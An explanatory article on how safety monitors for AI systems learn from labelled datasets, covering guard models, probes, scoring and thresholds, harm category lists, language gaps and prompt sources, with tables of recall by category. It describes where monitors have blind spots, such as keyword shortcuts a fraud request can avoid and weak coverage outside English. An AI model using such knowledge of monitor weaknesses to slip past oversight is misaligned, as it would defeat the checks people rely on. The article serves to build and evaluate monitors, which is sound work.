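# How the construction of safety datasets shapes which harms a monitor detects

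## What a monitor learns from a labelled dataset

A monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs during use and flags harmful ones. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users still get past that training, so developers add a monitor as a separate check. When the monitor flags something, the surrounding software may block the reply, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or just keep a record.

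Most monitors learn what is harmful from pieces of text labelled "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that with this traditional method, "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy", the written statement of what counts as unsafe. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The people who build the dataset therefore determine much of what the monitor will catch and miss, often without meaning to.

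### The main kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model trained further to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a general model with seven billion parameters to read a conversation and a list of harm categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and to answer "safe", or "unsafe" and the category. Many guard models have followed, some with adjustable strictness.

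Guard models have largely replaced classifiers trained on social media posts. In *GuardBench*, Bassani and Sanchez (2024) tested both kinds on 40 datasets. Llama Guard flagged 84% of one set of harmful instructions, while Detoxify, a classifier trained on toxic online comments, flagged 2%. Detoxify is also a much smaller model, so the gap is not due to training data alone.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe costs almost nothing to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes made about as few errors as a separate language model acting as judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs such probes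 in production. But each probe works with only one model. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe cannot screen a text before that model starts to process it, or protect a model whose internals the developer cannot access.

The remaining option is to ask a general language model whether a text breaks a given policy. Bassani and Sanchez found that an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model, which they had not fine-tuned for safety, often beat the original Llama Guard and improved considerably when they gave it a better-written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard combines features of a guard model and a prompted judge, since OpenAI trained it to reason from whatever policy the developer supplies. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

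The other obstacle is that a judge as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of every exchange. Developers therefore often run a cheap probe or small classifier on everything and send only the doubtful cases to a large model. A prompted judge depends less on a labelled dataset than the other kinds of monitor do, but its developers still need one to choose the wording of the prompt and to measure how well the judge works.

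### From labels to a score, and from a score to a flag

Training a monitor means showing it one labelled example after another. For each text the monitor produces a score *p* between 0 and 1. In a guard model this is typically the probability that its first word will be "unsafe". The training program compares *p* with the label *y*, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and computes a penalty called cross-entropy:

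loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Training adjusts the monitor's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole dataset. The penalty is small when the monitor has little confidence in a wrong answer, and grows without limit as that confidence approaches certainty.

Under the cross-entropy penalty, the best score a monitor can give a text is the share of similar texts in the training data that are labelled "unsafe". Suppose a dataset contains ten prompts so alike that the monitor cannot tell them apart, and annotators (the people or models who assign the labels) labelled seven of them unsafe. If the monitor gives each prompt the score *p*, the average penalty is −[0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log(1 − *p*)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), so the best score is *p* = 0.7. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper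 scoring rule, and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives cross-entropy as a standard example.

Real monitors only approximate this ideal. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) covers nine guard models and reports that they tend to be overconfident. It also reports that their scores are especially unreliable on jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. A guard model's score of 0.95 should not be treated as a 95% probability without checking its calibration.

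To turn the score into a decision, the developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every text that scores above it. The choice of threshold depends on which mistakes the developer most wants to avoid. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives (safe texts that look unsafe, such as a student's question about a famous data breach) 2. A developer with other priorities could set a different threshold for the same probe and flag quite different texts.

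### Measuring a monitor

The invented counts below describe a monitor's scores on 1,000 test examples. Each label is the gold label, the one the dataset treats as correct. It is usually a majority vote among annotators or an expert's judgement.

| Monitor's score | Gold label unsafe | Gold label safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or above | 80 | 45 |
| From 0.3 to just under 0.7 | 15 | 135 |
| Below 0.3 | 5 | 720 |
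| Total | 100 | 900 |

Suppose that the developer flags everything in the top row.

- Recall is the share of truly unsafe examples that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe examples that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly unsafe: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 2 × 0.80 × 0.64 / (0.80 + 0.64), which comes to 0.71. A harmonic mean stays low if either of its two parts is low.

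AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random unsafe example gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the probability that the unsafe example is in the top row and the safe one is in a lower row is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The probability that the unsafe example is in the middle row and the safe one is in the bottom row is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The two fall in the same row about 10% of the time, and these ties count half, so the AUC is about 0.76 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.93.

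If the developer now lowers the threshold to 0.3, recall rises to 95%, the false positive rate rises to 20% and F1 drops to 0.51, while the AUC does not change. A monitor can therefore have a high AUC and a very low F1. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested the guard model Qwen3Guard on cases of regulatory compliance, a task outside its training. Its AUC was 0.91, but its F1 at the built-in threshold was only 0.16. Resetting the threshold with a small labelled sample raised the F1 to 0.80, so the monitor was usable despite its low initial F1.

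Precision and F1 also depend on the share of unsafe examples in the test set, even if the monitor treats each text the same way. Nearly half of the datasets in GuardBench contain only unsafe examples. Bassani and Sanchez report only recall on those, so a monitor that flagged every text would score 100% on them.

### The selection rule and the labelling rule

All these figures take the gold label as the truth, and the training took it as the truth as well. It is worth being exact, then, about where the examples and their labels come from. Two rules produce any labelled dataset. The selection rule determines which texts got in: the sources, the search terms, the filters, the instructions to whoever wrote the prompts. The labelling rule determines what those texts were called. Neither rule need exist on paper. A trained monitor estimates the following quantity:

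P(label is "unsafe" | this text, and the text is in the dataset)

A monitor trained on a labelled dataset learns to estimate the probability that a text would be labelled harmful under the dataset's rules. The developer wants the probability that the text is harmful when a real user sends it. The two probabilities match only to the extent that the rules make the labels reflect harm in real use.

Llama Guard's dataset has an unusually clear record of how its texts were selected and labelled. Meta took the opening prompts from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected from red teamers, people who try to make a system behave harmfully so that the attempts can be recorded, and added replies from one of its own models. Of the resulting 13,997 prompts, 3,915 fell under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm. Under one labelling rule, if a user expressed an intent to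 self-harm, any reply that did not link to appropriate health resources counted as unsafe, even if it was entirely supportive. Another team could justify a different rule, and training on the same texts with the new labels would produce a different monitor.

The selection rule also sets the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, which alone can change a monitor's verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the makers of the Qwen language models, describes how doubling the proportion of safe examples made the guard model more permissive on borderline texts. In the ideal case, a monitor's score for a kind of text equals the share of those examples labelled unsafe. If there are three unsafe examples for every two safe ones, the score is 0.6. Doubling the number of safe examples changes the ratio to three to four and lowers the score to 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor no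 longer flags the text, even though the text, the policy and the existing labels are unchanged.

Researchers on bias in machine learning had earlier drawn much the same distinction. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, separate selection bias from label bias and note that a dataset can have either, both or neither. The distinction matters in practice because collecting more data may fix selection bias but leave label bias in place. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two engineers. One has a smile detector that works badly on women, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague collects more data on women for a hiring model that underrates them, but sees no change because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and the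 new ratings are biased in the same way as the old.

The evidence so far suggests that a guard model depends heavily on its training examples even when it receives the policy as part of its input. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the governing rule from their compliance cases, or swapped it for another, and detection accuracy stayed the same for every guard model and probe they tested. One guard model cited the right clause more than 90% of the time but barely changed its verdicts when they replaced the clause with a permissive one. Only models that reasoned step by step responded to the rule. Compliance is a special field and the effect may be weaker elsewhere, but until a test shows otherwise, builders should assume that the training examples influence a guard model more than the policy text does.

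### Three ways to lose a harm

A trained monitor can flag a harm reliably only if three conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the dataset contains examples of the harm, those examples are labelled "unsafe", and the features the monitor uses to recognise them are still present when the harm occurs in real use.

**The dataset has no examples of the harm.** A team might collect prompts about weapons, drugs and hate speech without thinking of romance fraud. If a user later asks for a month of affectionate messages to persuade a lonely widower to send money, the nearest texts in the training data are harmless love letters, so the monitor gives the request a low score.

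A monitor can miss a harm because examples of it were labelled safe. One team collects prompts about medicines, and its guidelines tell annotators to mark health questions as safe. Some of the prompts ask how to talk a diabetic relative out of taking insulin. The annotators follow the guidelines and mark these safe too, so the monitor learns to pass such requests. Collecting more of them under the same guidelines reinforces the mistake.

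**The monitor learns to recognise the harm by a feature that does not hold outside the dataset.** A third team has many correctly labelled fraud prompts, but the red teamers who wrote them nearly always used the word "scam" or "fake", which hardly any safe prompt contains. The monitor therefore relies on those words to detect fraud. It misses a real fraudster who asks for "a letter from the tax office requesting payment in gift cards", because the request contains neither word.

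The words "scam" and "fake" are a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without marking the harm itself. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans. The classifier had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. It did well on new scans from the same hospitals but badly on scans from elsewhere.

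Test data is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same sources as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines data as ID when texts and labels together follow the same probability distribution in training and in testing. The usual way to get an ID test set is to shuffle the dataset and set part of it aside, as Inan and colleagues did with a quarter of theirs.

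An ID test cannot detect any of the three losses. If nobody collected examples of romance fraud, the test set has none either. When the monitor passes the insulin request, the gold label also marks it as safe, so the test counts the answer as correct. The fraud prompts in the test set contain "scam" just as often as those in training, so the shortcut still works. An OOD test can expose the shortcut, and also the missing harm if the new source includes it. It reveals mislabelling only if the new source follows a different labelling rule or somebody rereads the labels. A poor OOD score may mean that the texts have changed, which Tamang and colleagues call covariate shift, or that the same text now deserves a different label, which they call semantic shift. The builder has to read the errors to find out which.

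### The steps of building a dataset

Developers usually build and test a monitor in the following order, though they go back and forth between steps. They choose the harms and write them down as categories. They collect prompts for each category from real users, public datasets or a language model, and they recruit red teamers and tell them what to try. They write labelling rules for annotators to apply, and someone decides how to handle disagreements, which settles the gold labels. The developers then look for duplicates and near-duplicates that could end up in both the training and test sets, split the data into those sets, and keep some whole datasets out of training. They train the monitor, choose a threshold, and test on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Last, they compare the results with what happens in real traffic.

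Once a monitor is in service, its scores can help determine which texts are used to train its successor. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose some new texts for labelling at random and others because the current monitor gave them high or uncertain scores. A harm that scores near zero can therefore enter the new dataset only through the random sample. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, so 10,000 prompts drawn at random would contain about four examples.

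## Choosing which harms to include

A random sample of real traffic contains few examples of any rare harm, so most builders start from a written list of harm categories and gather examples for each one. A harm missing from the list is usually missing from the test set too, so the test scores don't measure whether the monitor detects it.

### Where lists of harms come from

Many lists of harms start from the usage policies that AI companies publish. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests from 2024, took its seven categories from four such policies and from research on misuse. Each company chooses what to forbid, and their choices differ. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) note in *SORRY-Bench* that only a few safety datasets include legal advice or political campaigning, which some developers may want to restrict and others may not.

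The law is another starting point. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on eight regulatory frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and on 16 policies from nine companies, so it includes harms that other lists lack, such as automated decisions about who gets a loan. But a list based on law depends on the country. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the US constitution often protects it. A list of crimes also omits harms that are lawful or lead only to a civil claim.

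Some legal categories do not suit a monitor. In one AIR-Bench example prompt, a user asks an assistant at a bank to decide on a $50,000 loan, given the applicant's income, debts and credit score. A monitor that flagged this request would also flag much of the bank's ordinary work, so the bank needs another control on such decisions.

Builders also copy categories and prompts from earlier datasets. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 published in 2023. Copying saves work, but it passes on any gaps in the originals.

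The best-known list from an expert group comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. For the first version, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing lists and 50 datasets. They gave priority to a hazard if it met at least one of three conditions: most countries treat it as illegal, it poses a heightened risk to society, or it poses a heightened risk to individuals. This produced 13 categories, and they wrote tests for seven of them. The full version, *AILuminate*, tests 12:

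- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- sexual content
- privacy, defamation and intellectual property
- specialised advice on elections, finance, health and law

Even a list made this carefully has gaps, some of which come from practical rules. Vidgen and colleagues wanted each prompt to fit exactly one category, so that none would count twice. As a result, they wrote no prompts about terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, although they acknowledge that much of the weapons category involves terrorism. They also designed the first version only for adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant.

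All these lists of harms start with someone's idea of what could go wrong. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) reports concerns that such lists miss failures that occur in deployed systems, and some researchers now build lists from recorded incidents instead. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) includes one based on 499 publicly reported incidents. But incident records come mostly from English-language news (Gaikwad, 2026, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*), so they underrepresent harms to people whom that news seldom covers.

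### How much existing datasets cover

Most published counts of coverage concern datasets that test whether a language model refuses harmful requests, such as SORRY-Bench, AIR-Bench, HarmBench and AILuminate. Tests of monitors, such as GuardBench, instead check whether the monitor flags harmful text. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) warn in *BELLS-O* against treating a refusal benchmark as a test of monitors, because some of its prompts may be tailored to the model they were meant to attack. Gaps in refusal datasets still affect monitors, because people who build monitors often reuse the prompts. Waibl and colleagues themselves took some from SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

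The most detailed counts by category date from 2024 and are now out of date. Xie and colleagues merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and split the vague ones, so that "illegal activities" became fraud, animal-related crimes and so on. They then had the language model GPT-4 assign every prompt to a category. Four of the researchers read the prompts that fitted no category and revised the list until they agreed it was complete, with 44 categories. Hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented. Self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations of personal privacy were underrepresented, with less than a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud. To correct the imbalance, the team built a new dataset with ten prompts in each category.

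Merging earlier lists can only reveal an imbalance among harms that somebody has already thought of. Zeng and colleagues could look further because they built their list from regulations and company policies. They grouped 314 specific risks into 45 broader categories and checked which of these appeared in three leading benchmarks. HarmBench covered 12 categories, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, covered 32. Twenty-one categories had prompts in at most one benchmark. Non-consensual nudity, deterring people from voting or taking part in politics, and unfair market practices were among the categories missing from all three. The comparison included only these three benchmarks, so other datasets of the time may have filled some of the gaps.

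Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by meaning instead of starting from a list. They used a small language model to turn prompts from five datasets into embeddings, which are series of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They reduced each embedding to two numbers and grouped the resulting points with a clustering program. Six groups gave the clearest separation, with a silhouette score of about 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean tighter and better separated groups. GPT-4 then named the groups from sample prompts, using the category list of Aegis 2.0, one of the five datasets. The names included hate, illegal weapons and criminal planning. The GretelAI dataset focused heavily on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

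The clustering helps compare datasets that use different category names, but some of the separation may reflect prompt length and style instead of harm. Median prompt length is more than 700 characters in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, against 55 to 136 in the other three datasets. The clustering also can't show harms that have no prompts, and a harm with only a handful won't form its own group.

Newer reviews cover more datasets but count different things. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks defined in advance, while only two test for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 34% state explicitly which risks they address. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions such as sending email or running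 code. It reports that the benchmarks' definitions of harm are overwhelmingly Western and that none has had its results checked against real incidents.

Neither review repeats the counts by category, so it is unclear how far the imbalances of 2024 persist. In 2026, however, when Waibl and colleagues looked for existing prompts to fill 11 categories, they found too few on harm to minors and on "integrity and quality" and had to generate more.

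A builder cannot rely on the monitor to detect that a harm is missing from its list. *ProGuard* (2025) removed a random half of the categories from a list and asked guard models whether an unsafe text belonged to one of the remaining categories or to none. Most models did poorly at telling the difference.

### Gaps between languages

A category of harm can have many examples in English and none in another language. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 78.5% of the datasets were in English only. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined datasets that cover several languages. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with few, moderate and many resources. For each language separately, they compared each dataset's published description with the files that anyone can download. The table shows the results for six categories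 of harm. "Native" means that people wrote the texts in that language rather than translating them.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted translation only | Native and translated |
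| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

The lack of native texts on self-harm and sexual content matters because people often talk about both indirectly, using idioms and euphemisms that a translated English prompt will not contain. The translation itself can also fail. In one dataset, Hausa and Swahili went through the same process, with a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93, while the Hausa ones scored 66 but were released anyway.

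A language with more resources doesn't always have better coverage of every harm. Swahili has native data on misinformation, thanks to a project about an election, while French has none. The audit covers only three languages. One person rated each part of each dataset, so the details could change on a second reading, though the absence of any Hausa self-harm data is less open to interpretation.

Gaikwad calls the wider problem the threat-model coverage gap. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers, and the gap is the difference between the population the threat model was written for and the population that uses the system. Gaikwad argues that automated attack programs do not close the gap because they search for new ways to trigger the listed harms and cannot detect that the list is incomplete. Finding a new category of harm usually takes someone who knows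 a setting where it occurs.

Gaikwad accepts that developers can partly fix omissions by adding harms they learn about after release, but argues that this works best for people whose complaints reach the developer or the English-language press.

Gaikwad's own experiment supports only part of the argument. Gaikwad gave 75 HarmBench requests to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, compared with 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0013). However, a small guard model classified the replies, and no native speakers checked its labels. All the requests also came from an existing English list, so the experiment shows that protection against known harms is weaker in other languages, but it could not have found harms missing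 from that list.

### Recall by category in current guard models

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested what monitors catch by running 14 detectors on 79,331 English texts from four public datasets and sorting the unsafe texts into eight categories. The table gives the average recall and the results for three of the detectors. EthicalEye is a small classifier for toxic language, and the other two are guard models.

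| Category | Test items | Average of 14 | Qwen Guard | Llama Guard 4 | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 173 | 78% | 98% | 82% | 42% |
| Violence | 6,703 | 71% | 98% | 81% | 19% |
| Hate speech | 13,697 | 62% | 89% | 33% | 48% |
| Sexual content | 11,084 | 59% | 89% | 30% | 78% |
| Health misinformation | 591 | 57% | 82% | 57% | 22% |
| Harassment | 23,345 | 54% | 78% | 19% | 90% |
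| Profanity | 5,600 | 51% | 76% | 12% | 92% |
| Threats | 17,187 | 43% | 73% | 21% | 44% |

Recall does not rise with the number of test items. Self-harm has the fewest items but the highest average recall, while threats have the second most items and the lowest recall. The counts add up to more than the 43,393 unsafe texts, presumably because some texts fall into several categories. But these counts describe the test set, and a monitor learns from its training set. For many guard models, nobody outside the company can count the training examples in each category. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data of the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models as wholly or partly in-house. The results therefore cannot show whether the detectors were trained on too few threats.

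They do point to other causes, including where the test examples and their labels came from. Most of the threats and profanity came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text labelled by an automatic toxicity scorer. Any text that scored above 0.5 on at least one of seven scales counted as unsafe. All the self-harm examples came from BeaverTails, which human annotators labelled. The five detectors with the highest overall recall caught 62% to 80% of the unsafe texts in RealToxicityPrompts and 86% to 95% of those in BeaverTails. When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, so that only the more plainly toxic texts counted as unsafe, Qwen Guard's overall recall rose from 84% to 92%. Some of the threats counted as missed may therefore be borderline texts that a person would have called safe.

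A detector may also follow a different policy from the test. Llama Guard 4 uses the MLCommons hazards, which do not include profanity, so its score of 12% on profanity is roughly what its makers intended. EthicalEye shows the opposite pattern, scoring 92% on profanity and 19% on violence. Each does best on the kinds of harm it was built for. Results also depend on how strictly the labels are applied. Qwen Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's overall recall would have been 47% and it would have dropped from first place to tenth. The published recall and precision imply that it also flagged about 46% of the texts labelled safe.

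Wording can change recall greatly within one category. In *NodeSyn* (2026), one of three unnamed guard models failed to flag 14% of unsafe self-harm questions written by people, 11% of those from an ordinary language-model prompt, and 56% of those from NodeSyn, a method that generates questions for specific topics and groups of users. More examples of the first two kinds would not necessarily have helped the model detect the third.

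For current guard models, published results give better support to doubtful labels, a different policy and unfamiliar wording as explanations for blind spots than to low representation in training. Low representation may well cause some blind spots, and a category with no examples at all is an obvious risk. A builder who finds low recall in a category should read a sample of the missed texts before collecting more examples. To test whether the category has too few examples, the builder can train several copies of the monitor with, say, 50, 200 and 800 examples of it and compare their recall on the same test set. If recall has stopped rising, more examples of the same kind will not help.

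### A standard list or one for a single deployment

The main argument for a broad standard list is that it makes results comparable. Without one, two teams can both report 90% recall on "illegal activities" and mean different things. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, uses the MLCommons hazards for this reason, while noting that several organisations still use their own definitions. A standard list also lets a builder use datasets that other teams have already sorted, although merging them may require relabelling. Regulators may also expect certain categories. Waibl and colleagues matched their categories to the systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A broad list also includes harms that a small team would not think of, or would wrongly assume its users never raise.

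A deployment may need its own list of harms because the same words can be harmful in one place and routine in another. *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single risk category can have different implications in different fields of work. A question about lethal doses of a drug is normal on a service for hospital pharmacists but alarming on a homework helper for children. A standard list may also be too coarse. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when developers at the games platform Roblox tested guard models on a finer list that matched the platform's own rules, models that did well on the familiar public datasets did badly.

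Detecting a custom list of harms used to require a custom training set, but some guard models now accept categories from the user. *TRACE* names Nemotron Guard and YuFeng-XGuard as examples, and the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* accept a whole policy. This makes it easier to try a new category, but the developer still has to test it. Harsh and colleagues gave the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model a policy for each of their categories, and it caught only 25% of the unsafe texts. The automatic labels may partly explain this, but recall was also low, at 36%, on the texts that human annotators had labelled.

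For most deployments, it is sensible to start with a standard list of harms and adapt it. The builder reviews each category, drops those that do not apply and records why. The builder then adds harms from the service's own complaints and incident reports, and asks people who know its users, including speakers of each language it serves, what is missing. Narrow categories make the list easier to adapt, and Xie and colleagues recommend them because a developer who allows legal advice can drop that category without changing the rest. Narrow categories also reveal differences that a broad one hides. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, language models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide, although both belong to the same broader category.

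### Category sizes and reporting

An overall recall figure says little about small categories, because it weights each category by its share of the unsafe examples:

overall recall = sum over categories of (share of unsafe examples × recall in that category)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 unsafe examples and 20 of them, or 2%, are about self-harm. A monitor that flags the other 980 but none of these 20 has an overall recall of 98%, even though it detects none of the self-harm examples. In the test set of Harsh and colleagues, self-harm makes up 0.4% of the unsafe texts, so missing all of it would lower overall recall by only 0.4 points.

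One remedy is to also report the average recall across categories, counting each category equally. With ten categories, zero recall in one lowers this average by up to 10 points. The report should also include the lowest category recall, since any average can hide it.

Recall estimates are also uncertain for small categories. Suppose a monitor flags all ten examples in a category. If its true recall is *p*, the chance of ten hits is *p*¹⁰. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* that would produce ten hits less than 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*¹⁰ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.69, so a perfect score on ten examples is compatible with a true recall of only 69%. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so its results for any one category are just as uncertain. SORRY-Bench also rewords each prompt in 20 ways, but 20 versions of one request provide much less information than 20 separate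 requests.

The next table gives exact 95% intervals for larger categories.

| Unsafe examples in the category | True recall if the monitor flags all of them | True recall if it flags 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 93% to 100% | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 82% to 95% |
| 400 | 99% to 100% | 87% to 93% |

About 100 test examples per category are enough to find a serious blind spot, but not to show that one monitor is slightly better than another. Halving the width of a 95% confidence interval takes roughly four times as many examples. The intervals assume that the examples are independent, so near-copies should count as one example. A builder who checks 40 categories should expect about two of the intervals to miss the true value by chance, and should therefore test a surprising result on a second sample before acting on it.

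The size of a category in the test set should therefore depend on how precisely the builder needs to know its recall, not on the category's share of real traffic. A severe but rare harm may need 400 examples even if it accounts for one message in ten thousand. The builder can account for real frequencies afterwards. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real use. For one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, they estimate about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, even though the model refused more than 95% of the test requests in both. For a monitor, the equivalent figure is (1 − recall) × frequency. The builder has to consider severity separately, since a missed request for a nerve agent matters more than a missed insult.

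The report for each category should give the number of unsafe examples, their sources and languages, the recall with its interval, and the false positive rate on safe texts about the same subject. Both error rates are necessary because overall accuracy does not reveal which kind of error a model makes. In *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of ten moderation models on seven datasets, one model flagged 85% of the harmless content and another missed 54% of the harmful content. A false positive rate by category requires safe examples in every category, such as questions from worried relatives alongside the self-harm prompts. Harsh and colleagues could not report a false positive rate for each source because all their safe texts came from RealToxicityPrompts.

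The report should list the harms, languages and kinds of user that the dataset leaves out. If the builder considered a category but did not test it, the results table should show "not tested" instead of a recall figure, so that nobody mistakes the gap for a good result.

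## Collecting the prompts

Each harm category needs both safe and unsafe prompts. Prompts from the same source tend to share wording, length and tone. If most of the unsafe prompts come from one source and most of the safe prompts from another, a monitor can score well just by telling the two sources apart.

### Four sources of prompts

Besides red teamers, builders mostly get prompts from four sources. The table lists what each source tends to overrepresent and what it tends to lack.

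| Source | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | Short, direct requests that name the harm | Context, slang, indirect requests |
| Generated by a language model from keywords | The keywords themselves, tidy grammar, repeated sentence patterns | Harms and phrasings that nobody thought to ask for |
| Scraped from the web | Insults, opinions, well-known jailbreaks | Questions and instructions addressed to an assistant |
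| Logged from real users | Ordinary safe requests | Rare, severe harms and users of other services |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team generated prompts from keywords. The team split its safety policy into narrow categories, collected a few seed prompts for each, and had language models write more. To vary the results, the team listed keywords for each category, such as "bomb" and "TNT" for explosives, and asked for prompts built around one keyword at a time. The prompts cover more topics as a result, but most of them will contain a listed keyword, so they give the monitor little practice with requests that avoid those words.

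Generated text can also make a test too easy. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors for prompt injection, text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on test examples made from templates and 0.983 on examples from real sources. The gap was wider for their two weaker detectors.

Scraped text has the opposite problem, since people wrote it for other people. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that social media users typically post their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions or give instructions. Jailbreaks are an exception, because chatbot users often copy them from the web. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations, contains many exact copies of jailbreaks that circulate online. Scraping should therefore find popular jailbreaks but miss those that people keep private.

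Logs show how people really write to an assistant, but a random sample contains very few examples of a rare harm, as OpenAI found with self-harm. Logs also raise privacy problems, and few teams outside the large companies have logs.

### How detectors did on logged prompts

ToxicChat was the first public toxicity dataset built from real conversations with an AI system. Lin and colleagues randomly sampled opening prompts from two weeks of traffic in spring 2023 on the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. To save work, they treated prompts as non-toxic if Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave them a very low score. In a trial, this rule missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts. Four researchers labelled the rest. The final dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic.

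The detectors of the time did badly on the dataset. OpenAI's moderation service caught 12% of the toxic prompts and Perspective caught 3%. HateBERT, a model trained on abusive online posts, caught 77%, but only 6% of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The table shows most of the results.

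| Training data | Kind of text | F1 on ToxicChat | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 0.28 | 5% |
| ToxiGen | Generated by a language model | 0.31 | 80% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Scraped web text | 0.48 | 38% |
| ConvAbuse | Conversations with earlier chatbots | 0.52 | 32% |
| Six older datasets combined | Mixed | 0.43 | 5% |
| ToxicChat | Logged prompts | 0.72 | 84% |

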